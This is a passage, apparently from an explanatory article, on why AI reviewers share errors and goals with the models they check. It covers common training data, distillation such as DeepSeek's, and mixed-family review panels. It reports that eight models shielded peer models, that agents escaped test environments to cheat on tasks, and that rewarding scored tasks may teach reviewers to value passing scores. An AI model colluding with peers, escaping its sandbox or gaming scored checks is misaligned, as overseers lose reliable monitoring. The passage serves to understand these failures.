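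The causes are not well understood. Goel and colleagues found that harder questions explained little of the trend, and that the trend was stronger among models with extra training to follow instructions. Developers use much of the same public web text, and some train their models on other models' outputs. In January 2025, for instance, the Chinese company DeepSeek released small models it had made by training Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on text from its own R1 model. Subliminal learning is less of a worry in such cases because the teacher and student have different base models, but the student can still learn the teacher's mistakes from answers that contain them.

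Using a rival developer's model still helps somewhat, because models that share a developer or an architecture make more similar errors, but it's hard to say how much. He and Yu's mixed panel did far better than a single reviewer, but the two differed in more than model family, so the whole improvement can't be attributed to the mix of families.

Using models from different companies seems to protect even less against shared goals than against shared errors. The eight models that shielded their peers came from six companies in the United States and China. After the Hugging Face attack, The Decoder reported that Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents, in which its agents escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks. It also reported that METR had documented dozens more across all the major developers. These companies all reward models for succeeding at tasks that software can score,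 so a reviewer from a competitor may have learned to value a passing score as much as the agent it is checking does.
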